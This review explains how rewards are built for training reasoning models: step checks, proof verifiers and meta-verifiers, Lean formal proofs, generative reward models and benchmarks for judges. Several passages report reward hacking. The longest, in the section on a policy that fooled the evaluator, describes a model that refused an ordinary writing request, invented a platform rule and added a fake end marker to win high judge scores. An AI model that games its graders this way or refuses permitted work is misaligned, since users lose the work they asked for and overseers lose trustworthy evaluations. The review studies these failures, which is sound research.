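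Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided many of these problems by generating synthetic arithmetic problems whose correct steps are known exactly. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on problems with 11 to 14 operations and tested it on problems with 15 to 20. Adding step checks to the reward raised accuracy on the longer problems by 4 to 5%. A mixture with 80% of the weight on the steps worked well, and so did rewarding a correct answer only if every step was also correct. Test answers were also counted as correct only if all their steps were, which favoured policies trained on steps but is the relevant standard if the aim is sound reasoning.

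Unlike a weighted sum, the strict rule also gives a policy no reward for good-looking steps unless it reaches the right answer, so planning without solving, stopping early and padding all earn nothing extra. But rewards become rarer, which could leave a weak policy with nothing to learn from. With a learned PRM, the rule would also reject correct solutions whenever the PRM wrongly marked a step as incorrect.

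For short problems with known answers, a learned PRM therefore mostly speeds up learning, and it still needs an answer check. The case for step scores is stronger on long tasks, where a single final result gives little information about dozens of separate decisions. This holds only if the weight on step scores is reduced before the policy learns to raise the judge's scores without doing the task better. So far, the evidence on long tasks comes largely from one 9-billion-parameter model and 26 Fine Cut test tasks.

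## Grading whole proofs

A proof problem has no final answer to match, so the reward has to come from judging the argument. Scoring each step is not enough, because a proof can omit a case even if every step is sound. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) published a detailed method for grading whole proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained one DeepSeek model both to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and to grade them.

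### A verifier trained on expert scores

The team collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a sample of the results. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap got 0.

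Suppose someone tries to prove that $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 6 for every integer $n$. They factor the expression as $(n-1)n(n+1)$ and note that one of these consecutive integers must be even. They then claim that the expression is divisible by 3 because it equals 0, 6 and 24 for $n$ = 1, 2 and 3. Checking three consecutive values of $n$ is enough, since they cover every remainder on division by 3, but the proof doesn't include this explanation, so an expert might give it 0.5.

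The verifier reads the problem and the proof, without a reference solution, then lists any flaws and gives a score. Its first reward was

$$R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ the verifier's. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise. For the example, a verifier that answers 0.5 earns 1, and one that answers 0 or 1 earns 0.5.

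### Checking that reported flaws are real

This reward does not depend on the list of flaws. A verifier could wrongly list the factorisation as an error and still earn full reward for answering 0.5. The verifier's training does not penalise such invented flaws, but they do harm later, when the policy revises its proofs in response to them.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a meta-verifier on these scores. It judges whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

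$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. The table applies both rewards to the example, with plausible values for $R_{\text{meta}}$.

| Verifier's response | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | First reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, reports the missing explanation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
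| 0.5, reports a false error in the factorisation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, calls the missing explanation fatal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of the gain could be reward hacking, because the verifier was trained to raise the meta-verifier's score.

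A model can correctly reject a flawed proof but give the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts and reasons with expert analyses of 888 university-level proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but it both rejected the proof and gave reasons that matched the experts' for only 55.1% of them. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. Models can also give wrong or incomplete reasons when they correctly choose the better of two answers.

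### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The policy's basic reward is the verifier's score for its proof. But when the policy wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded the assessment too:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76 \, R_Y + 0.24 \, R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

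Here $R_Y = s$ is the verifier's score for the proof $Y$, $s'$ is the score the policy gives its own proof, and $R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$ is the quality of the written self-assessment $Z$.

| Policy's response to the example problem | $s$ | $s'$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the missing explanation, claims a complete proof | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Leaves the gap and admits it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
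| Leaves the gap, claims a complete proof | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Fails completely and admits it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Fails completely, claims a complete proof | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The policy receives more reward for admitting a gap in its proof than for hiding it, and the most for repairing it. This is meant to train the policy to look for flaws in its own proof and fix them before answering.

The formula has two weaknesses. It rewards agreement with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only when the verifier is right. If the verifier overlooks the gap and gives the proof 1, a policy that reports the gap earns at most 0.88, while one that claims a complete proof can earn 1. The formula also favours confident claims over cautious ones. If a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, claiming 1 earns an average $R_{\text{score}}$ of 0.6, while claiming 0.5 earns 0.5.

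The trained policy could identify its better proofs. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the proofs it scored highest did much better than its average proof, although the team's own verifier graded them. Shao and colleagues report no run without the self-assessment reward, so its contribution is unclear. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, largely reused the recipe to train a model from NVIDIA but set the weight on self-assessment to zero. Their system still won gold at the 2026 IMO. This suggests that this reward isn't essential when a search can use separate verifiers, but the comparison isn't clean because one of the system's three models had learned self-assessment from examples.

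### Labelling harder proofs automatically

A better policy makes subtler mistakes, so the verifier needs new training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as stronger models wrote the answers. Expert labelling also takes longer on harder proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced it with repeated verification:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof $n$ times.
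2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, the model runs $m$ meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label. If no reported flaw survives, the label is 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to experts.

Suppose eight analyses score the example proof. Five give it 1, two give it 0.5 for the missing explanation, and one gives it 0.5 for a factorisation error that does not exist. Meta-verification confirms the two analyses that cite the missing explanation and rejects the one that cites the factorisation error, so with $k$ = 2 the label is 0.5, whereas a majority vote would have given 1.

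Repeating the analysis helps because a single analysis often misses a flaw. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, eight independent analyses all miss it 17% of the time, and 64 all miss it less than once in a million times. But the analyses come from one model, so they are not really independent, and repeating them does not help find a flaw that the model cannot recognise.

In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced the experts entirely. The team says the labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no figure.

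### Competition results and their cost

Experts graded the final proofs, so these results do not depend on the verifier's accuracy.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two are gold-medal scores, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beat the best human score of 90.

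These results required an extensive search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. In every round after that, it took the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight analyses, preferring those that reported flaws. It then wrote one revision for each pair, or 512 per round. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds, so a hard problem could take about 8,000 revisions. The results therefore reflect the policy and its verifier working together with a great deal of computation, and don't show how well the policy does in a single attempt.

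### Formal proofs and the statements they prove

Proof assistants such as Lean offer a much more reliable check. The policy writes its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The reward can be 1 if the kernel accepts the proof. Seed-Prover works this way and also solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025. Gupta and Joshi describe *JURY-RL*, which uses Lean to check a policy's most common answer when no reference answer is available. One policy trained this way averaged 35.40% on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% when trained with reference answers.

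But the kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, which someone must first translate from the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems in 13 versions, about 10,000 problems in all. Automated checks raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, the checks also produced a formal demonstration of a defect, such as a counterexample or assumptions that nothing can satisfy. These totals are not error rates, because many problems appear in several versions and half of the 398 are unsound axioms in a single collection.

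Some mismatches are easy to overlook. One translation of a linear algebra exercise left out the condition that the space is finite-dimensional, which the theorem needs. Another kept an inequality but dropped the request to say when equality holds. Lean's conventions also cause mismatches, since 2 − 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers and dividing by zero gives 0.

In training, a false statement would only waste computation, since every attempt to prove it fails and the group of attempts gives no signal. A statement that is too weak is worse, because the model would be rewarded for proving something easier than the intended problem. Outside training, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a weaker version of Erdős Problem 124 than Paul Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

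The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the `apply?` command could report success without an ordinary kernel check. At least three published proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using patched software and the strictest available checks for any reward.

No program can fully check the translation, because one side of the comparison is in ordinary language. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to look for mismatches. The model found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Checking by hand is slow, so the paper did it only for selected high-risk statements.

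The difficulty is much smaller for a single famous theorem than for a training set, which contains thousands of statements that may each have had one reader or none. A critic objected that one condition in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) replies that trivial steps cannot invalidate a proof that a sound kernel accepts. The proof's final statement is the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, so anyone can inspect it.

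### How accurate proof graders are now

Graders of ordinary written proofs tend to accept proofs they should reject. Kong and colleagues' results for models from the first half of 2026 show that graders differ widely.

| Verifier | Correct proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 |

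GPT-5.5 scores 0.52 and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.34 on the index $J$, which is one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. The researchers made the test hard by selecting proofs on which a verifier gave conflicting verdicts across repeated runs. They also trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier, rewarding it for giving reasons that matched the experts', and counted a proof as correct only if the verifier accepted it in all eight analyses. On a separate set of proofs, this verifier clearly outperformed GPT-5.5.

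Smaller verifiers have the same bias. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 20,904 labelled proofs. For most of these proofs, three language models had to agree on the label, and people then audited samples from each source. The largest model judged 82.4% of proofs correctly on the team's own test but only 69.4% on the independent ProofBench. The 8-billion-parameter model was 76.8% accurate overall but caught only about 57% of the flawed proofs, which implies that it accepted about 90% of the correct ones.

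A reference solution makes grading easier. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) found that the better judges, when given one, agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions 84% to 88% of the time. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. The best inexpensive judges did about as well as the leading models. Even when three judges had to agree to pass a proof, human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed.

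Human graders do not always agree on a proof's grade. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in olympiad solutions and had two experts grade them from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. They still agreed more closely than any of the 20 models tested.

### Signs of exploitation

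The clearest example of reward exploitation so far comes from training a grader. Yang and colleagues rewarded ProofVerifier only for the right verdict, so even a random guess earned the reward about half the time. Early in training, the model accepted most proofs, and its acceptances were much shorter than its rejections. Standard GRPO gives each token of a short answer more weight, so it reinforced these short acceptances until the reasoning almost disappeared. Weighting all tokens equally instead produced ever longer, repetitive text. Combining the two weightings kept the length stable.

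The model also sometimes wrote garbled reasoning that still ended in the right verdict. These responses made up 0.6% to 2.0% of one sample, but rewarding them could make them spread and ruin the model within 5 to 10 steps. The team added a second model that withheld the reward from garbled responses. Unlike a meta-verifier, this second model did not check whether the reported flaws were real. Yang and colleagues used ProofVerifier to choose among finished proofs but not to train a policy, so its resistance to exploitation is untested.

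In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with rewards from GPT-OSS-20B, which graded proofs from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme for each problem. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised the model's ProofBench score from 33.3% to 44.9%, but its IMO-ProofBench score only from 39.5% to 40.0%. Gemini 3 Pro graded both tests. An experienced evaluator read a sample of the proofs and found no clear reward hacking, although Gemini was sometimes slightly generous and had badly overrated one solution. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one reader and concerns the test grader, not the grader that supplied the reward.

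The strongest independent check comes from the official IMO graders. Moshkov and colleagues' system generated about 2.31 billion tokens and used 4,800 GPU-hours. During its search, it accepted a proof only if all 16 of its verifiers' judgements gave full marks. The official graders gave it 30 out of 42, one point above the gold threshold, while its own verifiers and a separate jury of models both estimated about 32. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. A search that keeps the highest-scoring proofs also favours proofs that the verifier wrongly scores highly, so the inflated estimate does not show that the policy learned to exploit the verifier in training. But the jury made the same mistake without taking part in the search, so checking the proofs with other models would not have revealed it.

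## Reward models that write out their judgement

A proof is valid or flawed regardless of what graders think, but most requests, such as for a letter of apology or a short story, have no objectively correct answer. The reward for these usually comes from a model of people's preferences. A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer only a score, while a generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its verdict. People can read the assessment, but correct verdicts often come with poor reasons, and policies have learned to produce answers that deceive even judges that reason at length.

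### From a number to a critique

The reward model usually reads a prompt and two answers, writes a critique of both and picks the better one. It receives a reward of 1 if its pick matches the human choice and 0 otherwise. GRPO then reinforces the critiques that led to a matching pick. The reward model learns much as a policy learns to solve mathematics problems, with the human choice as the reference answer.

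Mahan, Phung and colleagues built an early version without GRPO in *Generative Reward Models* (2024). They had Llama-3.1-8B write critiques, then trained it to prefer critiques whose verdict matched the human choice over the others. In one example, a user asked for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer named a dolphin and a shark, and the other listed sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained model picked the longer list because it was more detailed, while the trained model picked the shorter one because the user had asked for two.

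On answer pairs like those in its training data, the trained model was about as accurate as models that wrote no critiques (roughly 74%). On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs from other sources, it scored 81.9%, while the best model without critiques scored 78.9%. But the 81.9% comes from a majority vote over 32 critiques, which added 3.8 points, so the model would not have led with a single critique. Its advantage was much clearer after training on reasoning problems alone. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the model with critiques then scored 87.2%, the best one without them scored 70.8%, and the Bradley–Terry model did worse than chance.

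*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds GRPO to the training method. Its 27-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-GRM, first writes principles for judging the request, then critiques the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. The reward in training is +1 if the preferred answer gets the highest score and −1 otherwise, including for a tie. Because the critiques vary from sample to sample, adding up several sets of scores gives a finer and more accurate result. Repeated sampling doesn't help a discriminative model, which returns the same score every time.

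Several similar systems followed in May 2025. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) showed that a judge can learn to reason without examples of reasoning, using only rewards for its verdicts. *J1* (2025) added rewards for consistency to counter position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. *Think-RM* (2025) lists the usual claims for generative reward models: they need less training data, cope better with unfamiliar tasks and give reasons that people can read. Liu and colleagues also say in their survey that discriminative models in particular struggle when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

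The advantage seems to depend on size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared discriminative and generative reward models on seven benchmarks. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best discriminative model averaged 68.7% and the best generative one 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the generative model, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) A generative model with 32 billion parameters averaged 73.0%, slightly ahead of a discriminative one with 70 billion (71.8%). The models also differed in starting point and training data, so size may not be the only cause.

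### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the quality of a judge's written reasons separately from the accuracy of its verdicts. The researchers used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared two answers and explained their choice. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped vague ones, and the researchers kept examples with three to seven points. The judge under test lists its own reasons, usually five, before giving its verdict. Another language model then matches these reasons to the experts' points and scores each match from 0 to 1.

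Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so a single broad complaint can't count several times. Rationale consistency is the average share of human points that the judge recovers:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $S_k$ the total match score for example $k$, and $H_k$ its number of human points.

In one example, a user wants adverts for a game called Tips. The adverts must say that playing in advance relieves stress and stay within 100 characters. The expert and two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, preferred answer B.

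| Expert's point | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Found | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advert | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds the character limit | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out playing in advance | Found | Missed |

Both models get full marks for accuracy, but o3 scores 75% for rationale consistency and o3-mini scores zero. o3-mini gave response B credit for its heading, "Under 100 Characters", and its emoji, instead of counting the characters.

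Across 19 models, rationale consistency and accuracy generally rose together, but some models with similar accuracy differed in rationale consistency. On this measure, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro. A judge can match human choices by following cues that tend to go with better answers, such as clear formatting, but these cues do not help it find the specific fault that an expert found.

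The measure seems stable. Two different matching models gave nearly identical scores, and the ranking of judges stayed similar on 207 creative-writing examples with other annotators. Even the best models scored only about 40%, but this is better than it sounds, because a judge that may list only five reasons cannot recover seven points and gets no credit for a sound reason that the expert left out. The share of points that a second expert would recover would be a fairer benchmark than 100%.

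The paper uses the term "deceptive alignment" for correct verdicts with wrong reasons. The term usually means that a model hides its real aims, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the judges did so.

### Rewarding the reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO on a hybrid reward, which multiplies the verdict reward (1 or 0) by a score for the reasons:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \cdot \frac{1}{H} \sum_{k} P_k \, m_k$$

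Here $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 if not, $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match, and $H$ is the number of human points. The table applies the formula to an example in which the judge and the expert each give four reasons.

| Judge's response | Verdict-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, all four reasons match | 1 | 1.00 |
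| Right verdict, first and third match | 1 | 0.42 |
| Right verdict, third and fourth match | 1 | 0.21 |
| Right verdict, none match | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict, all four match | 0 | 0 |

The hybrid reward gives higher scores to judges that put the most important reasons first. Extra reasons at the end of the list are not penalised and may match by luck, so a judge could raise its score by padding the list. The later tests used a fixed number of reasons, so padding can't explain the improvement below.

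| Measure (%) | Before training | Verdict-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| Policy's score, hard prompts | 12.6 | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Policy's score, creative writing | 41.1 | 62.0 | 69.1 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The verdict-only judge and the hybrid-reward judge earned almost the same verdict reward throughout, so careful checking did not raise the verdict-only judge's reward, and that judge gradually stopped checking. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the hybrid reward, this share fell to 0.05%, and nearly 99% of reasons cited concrete evidence. However, these reasons included only 37% of the experts' points, so many of them were not the reasons behind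 people's decisions.

The judge's verdicts improved along with its reasons. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the hybrid reward raised accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1% on *RM-Bench* (2024), a test of subtle differences between answers, and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of harder reasoning. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge's verdicts then contradicted its reasoning.

The last two rows of the table give Arena-Hard v2 scores for policies trained with the 30-billion-parameter judges. In this benchmark, a language model compares the policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The hybrid reward's 7-point lead in creative writing is well outside the margin of error, but its 2-point lead on hard prompts is not. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that creative prompts contain many small requirements, such as word limits, which a careless judge fails to check.

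The gain in rationale consistency was 12.1 points on HelpSteer3 but only 1.4 points on creative writing. For creative writing, the main benefit was preventing the 7-point decline that verdict-only training caused.

### Why preferences are easier to guess than answers

Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique. They counted a critique as sound if it was similar enough to the human critique. Critiques were flawed in 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On MATH-500 mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

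The main reason is the number of possible answers. Suppose a judge sees the real difference in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest. It gets 80% of its verdicts right, and a quarter of those are lucky guesses. If a model solves 60% of problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and guesses the rest, luck adds only 0.04 percentage points. Developers of mathematics datasets often remove multiple-choice questions for this reason, but a comparison of two answers has only two possible verdicts. Mathematics has the same problem when a model only has to accept or reject a proof.

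One possible remedy is to ask another model whether the critique is right, as in the meta-verification of proofs, but this worked poorly for preferences. On a small sample of 49 labelled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged critiques correctly 73% of the time when it saw only the critique, and 92% of the time when it could compare the main arguments with a human critique. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%.

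Human critiques are expensive, so Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict how well a critique would match a human one. They used its predictions as scores for answer pairs that had no human critique. They had to keep retraining this model because its accuracy declined as the judge's style changed. Rewarding critiques only where human ones existed, and verdicts alone elsewhere, worked worse than ignoring critiques, probably because the two rewards conflicted.

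With the full method, the 7-billion-parameter judge's average over the seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. The gains from using the judge were larger. When it picked the best of eight programs on HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, 86.0% passed the software tests, compared with 77.1% without selection. Selection by a judge trained only on verdicts lowered the figure to 75.0%. These results are stronger evidence than any comparison by a language model because they rely on software tests. In a training run of 100 steps, the policy trained with the new judge won 52% of comparisons against the one trained with the verdict-only judge, lost 39% and tied the rest, averaged over four LLM judges. The winning policy's answers were shorter, so length does not explain the result.

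### One judge for several domains

A general-purpose reward model has to check derivations in mathematics, test edge cases in code and recognise harmful intent in safety questions. Developers usually train it on a mixture of data from all three domains. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, found that these skills interfere with one another. They added data from one domain at a time to the training set of a 7-billion-parameter judge and measured its accuracy on RewardBench.

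| Training data | Safety (%) | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Mathematics | 68.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| All three, with RM-OPD | 84.1 | 95.8 | 95.0 |

Training on mathematics helped with code but hurt safety, and each new domain cost some accuracy in mathematics. To a first approximation, one update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on domain $e$ by

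$$\Delta L_e \approx -\eta \Big( \lambda_e \lVert g_e \rVert^2 + \sum_{d \neq e} \lambda_d \, g_e \cdot g_d \Big)$$

where $g_d$ is the gradient for domain $d$ and $\lambda_d$ its weight in the mixture. If two gradients point in partly opposite directions, their product is negative, and progress on one domain undoes progress on the other.

In RM-OPD, Su and colleagues avoided mixing the rewards by training a separate specialist for each domain with GRPO. A single student model then wrote critiques, and the specialist for each critique's domain scored every token. The score was the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probability under the specialist and its probability under the student. Mathematical critiques are long and made up 63% of all tokens, so the team also reweighted the domains. Without reweighting, accuracy was 3.4 points lower in code and 2.5 points lower in safety. The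 student averaged 79.5% over 12 tests, about the same as the specialists in their own domains (79.1%).

Feedback on every token does not guarantee sound reasons. The specialists learned from verdict rewards and a format penalty, so they may have passed on the superficial habits that Wang, Liu and colleagues found.

The skills transferred weakly to other kinds of request. On everyday chat, the student reached 61.0%, compared with 59.4% for the untrained model and 58.1% after ordinary mixed training. In picking the best of several pieces of creative writing, it beat mixed training by 5.3 points, but it scored 2.8 points lower when comparing two pieces at a time. Similarly, Mahan and colleagues had found that their judge trained on reasoning problems scored 75.0% on RewardBench's other categories, below the untrained model's 78.0%. Writing out reasons seems to limit the loss of accuracy outside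 the training domains more than it improves judgement there.

### Do reward benchmarks predict training results?

RewardBench and its successors measure how often a reward model picks the best answer from a fixed set. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder, with new prompts and four answers to choose from instead of two, and models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

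Such scores predict the results of best-of-$n$ selection fairly well. *RM-Bench* found this for code and mathematics, and Malik and colleagues found it more broadly. The scores are less reliable for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different policies, and that accuracy predicts results less well for PPO than for best-of-$n$. A likely reason is that training changes the policy's answers, while best-of-$n$ only selects among them. Malik and colleagues also found that results can be much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, so the top-ranked reward model may be the wrong choice for a given policy.

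In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a judge with lower benchmark scores often trained better policies. For each request, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote a list of yes-or-no requirements. The same model scored two answers on each requirement, with small programs helping to score those that could be checked exactly. The answer with the higher weighted average was treated as better, and a 7-billion-parameter policy learned from these preferences. The table compares this judge with Skywork and ArmoRM, two leading discriminative models.

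| Test (%) | Untrained policy | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: RewardBench, reasoning | – | 98.1 | 97.3 | 88.5 |
| Judge: RewardBench, safety | – | 93.0 | 90.5 | 71.4 |
| Policy: FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Policy: InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Policy: Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| Policy: AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 37.1 |

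Only the checklist judge improved the policy on every test. Its clearest advantage was on FollowBench and InFoBench, which, like a checklist, measure whether an answer meets explicit requirements. Skywork did better on the two tests of general conversation. The results show that RewardBench measures something different from how useful a judge is for training these policies, but not that checklists are better in general.

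The checklist itself improved the policy. When the same large model judged answers without one, the resulting policy scored only 70.3% on FollowBench. In one case, the judge without a checklist gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled one, while the judge with a checklist gave them 95 and 0. Early policies still exploited the checklists by writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every list that the response address the request directly. They also collected all the answer pairs before training, which gave the policy little chance to find weaknesses in the judge.

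### A policy that fooled the evaluator too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against LLM judges for up to 1,200 steps. As in Gao's experiments, a large model supplied the "gold" scores, here OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The judges used in training were smaller Qwen3 models that had learned to reproduce those scores, which ran from 0 to 9. Some gave only a score, and others first imitated the gold judge's written reasoning. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means chance and 100 means perfect agreement.

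| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's gold score by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, score only, with criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose |

Agreement on fixed answers did not predict the outcome, since the judge with the highest agreement failed and one with nearly the lowest succeeded. Larger score-only judges delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it, and a KL penalty did not help. Policies trained with judges that reasoned for about 980 tokens per verdict reached higher gold scores than those trained with judges that used 43 or 200.

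The gold scores of the successful policies rose slowly at first, then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers read the answers of a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. When a prompt asked for 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed, the model refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, a note that the refusal was correct, and an invented rule banning this exact request. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them followed this pattern.

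The gold judge's instructions already contained rules against such tricks, and several rewritten versions also failed to stop them. The trick also worked on a different judge with a different task. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 compares two answers, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5. Another policy, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% there and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3 on both. It invented extra requirements that its answer met, and GPT-4.1 treated them as the user's. Policies based on two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the effect also depends on the policy.

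Simple tricks worked less well on the reasoning judges, so the policy learned one that also worked on the gold judge. The reasoning judges had been trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, so they probably shared its weaknesses. Using several judges may not solve this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that they counted as only about two independent votes.

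This weakens the evidence that better critiques train better policies. The 7-point gain in creative writing that Wang, Liu and colleagues reported was measured on the same benchmark section where fabricated refusals scored 89.6%. The policy comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues also relied on LLM judges, and it stopped after 100 steps, long before the point where the Llama policy's gold score rose sharply. Judges that learn to look for concrete evidence may well resist such tricks better, since o3-mini erred in the advert example by accepting an answer's claim about itself. Testing this would take a much longer training run, with people reading the answers at the end.

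## Rubrics as rewards in medicine and science

A rubric lists weighted criteria for one prompt in advance, and the judge only checks whether an answer meets each of them. Without a rubric, a judge that compares two answers must also choose the criteria, so a policy can influence the result by inventing requirements. In medicine and science, researchers now often use the rubric score as the reward, so whoever writes the criteria largely determines what the policy learns.

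### How HealthBench scores an answer

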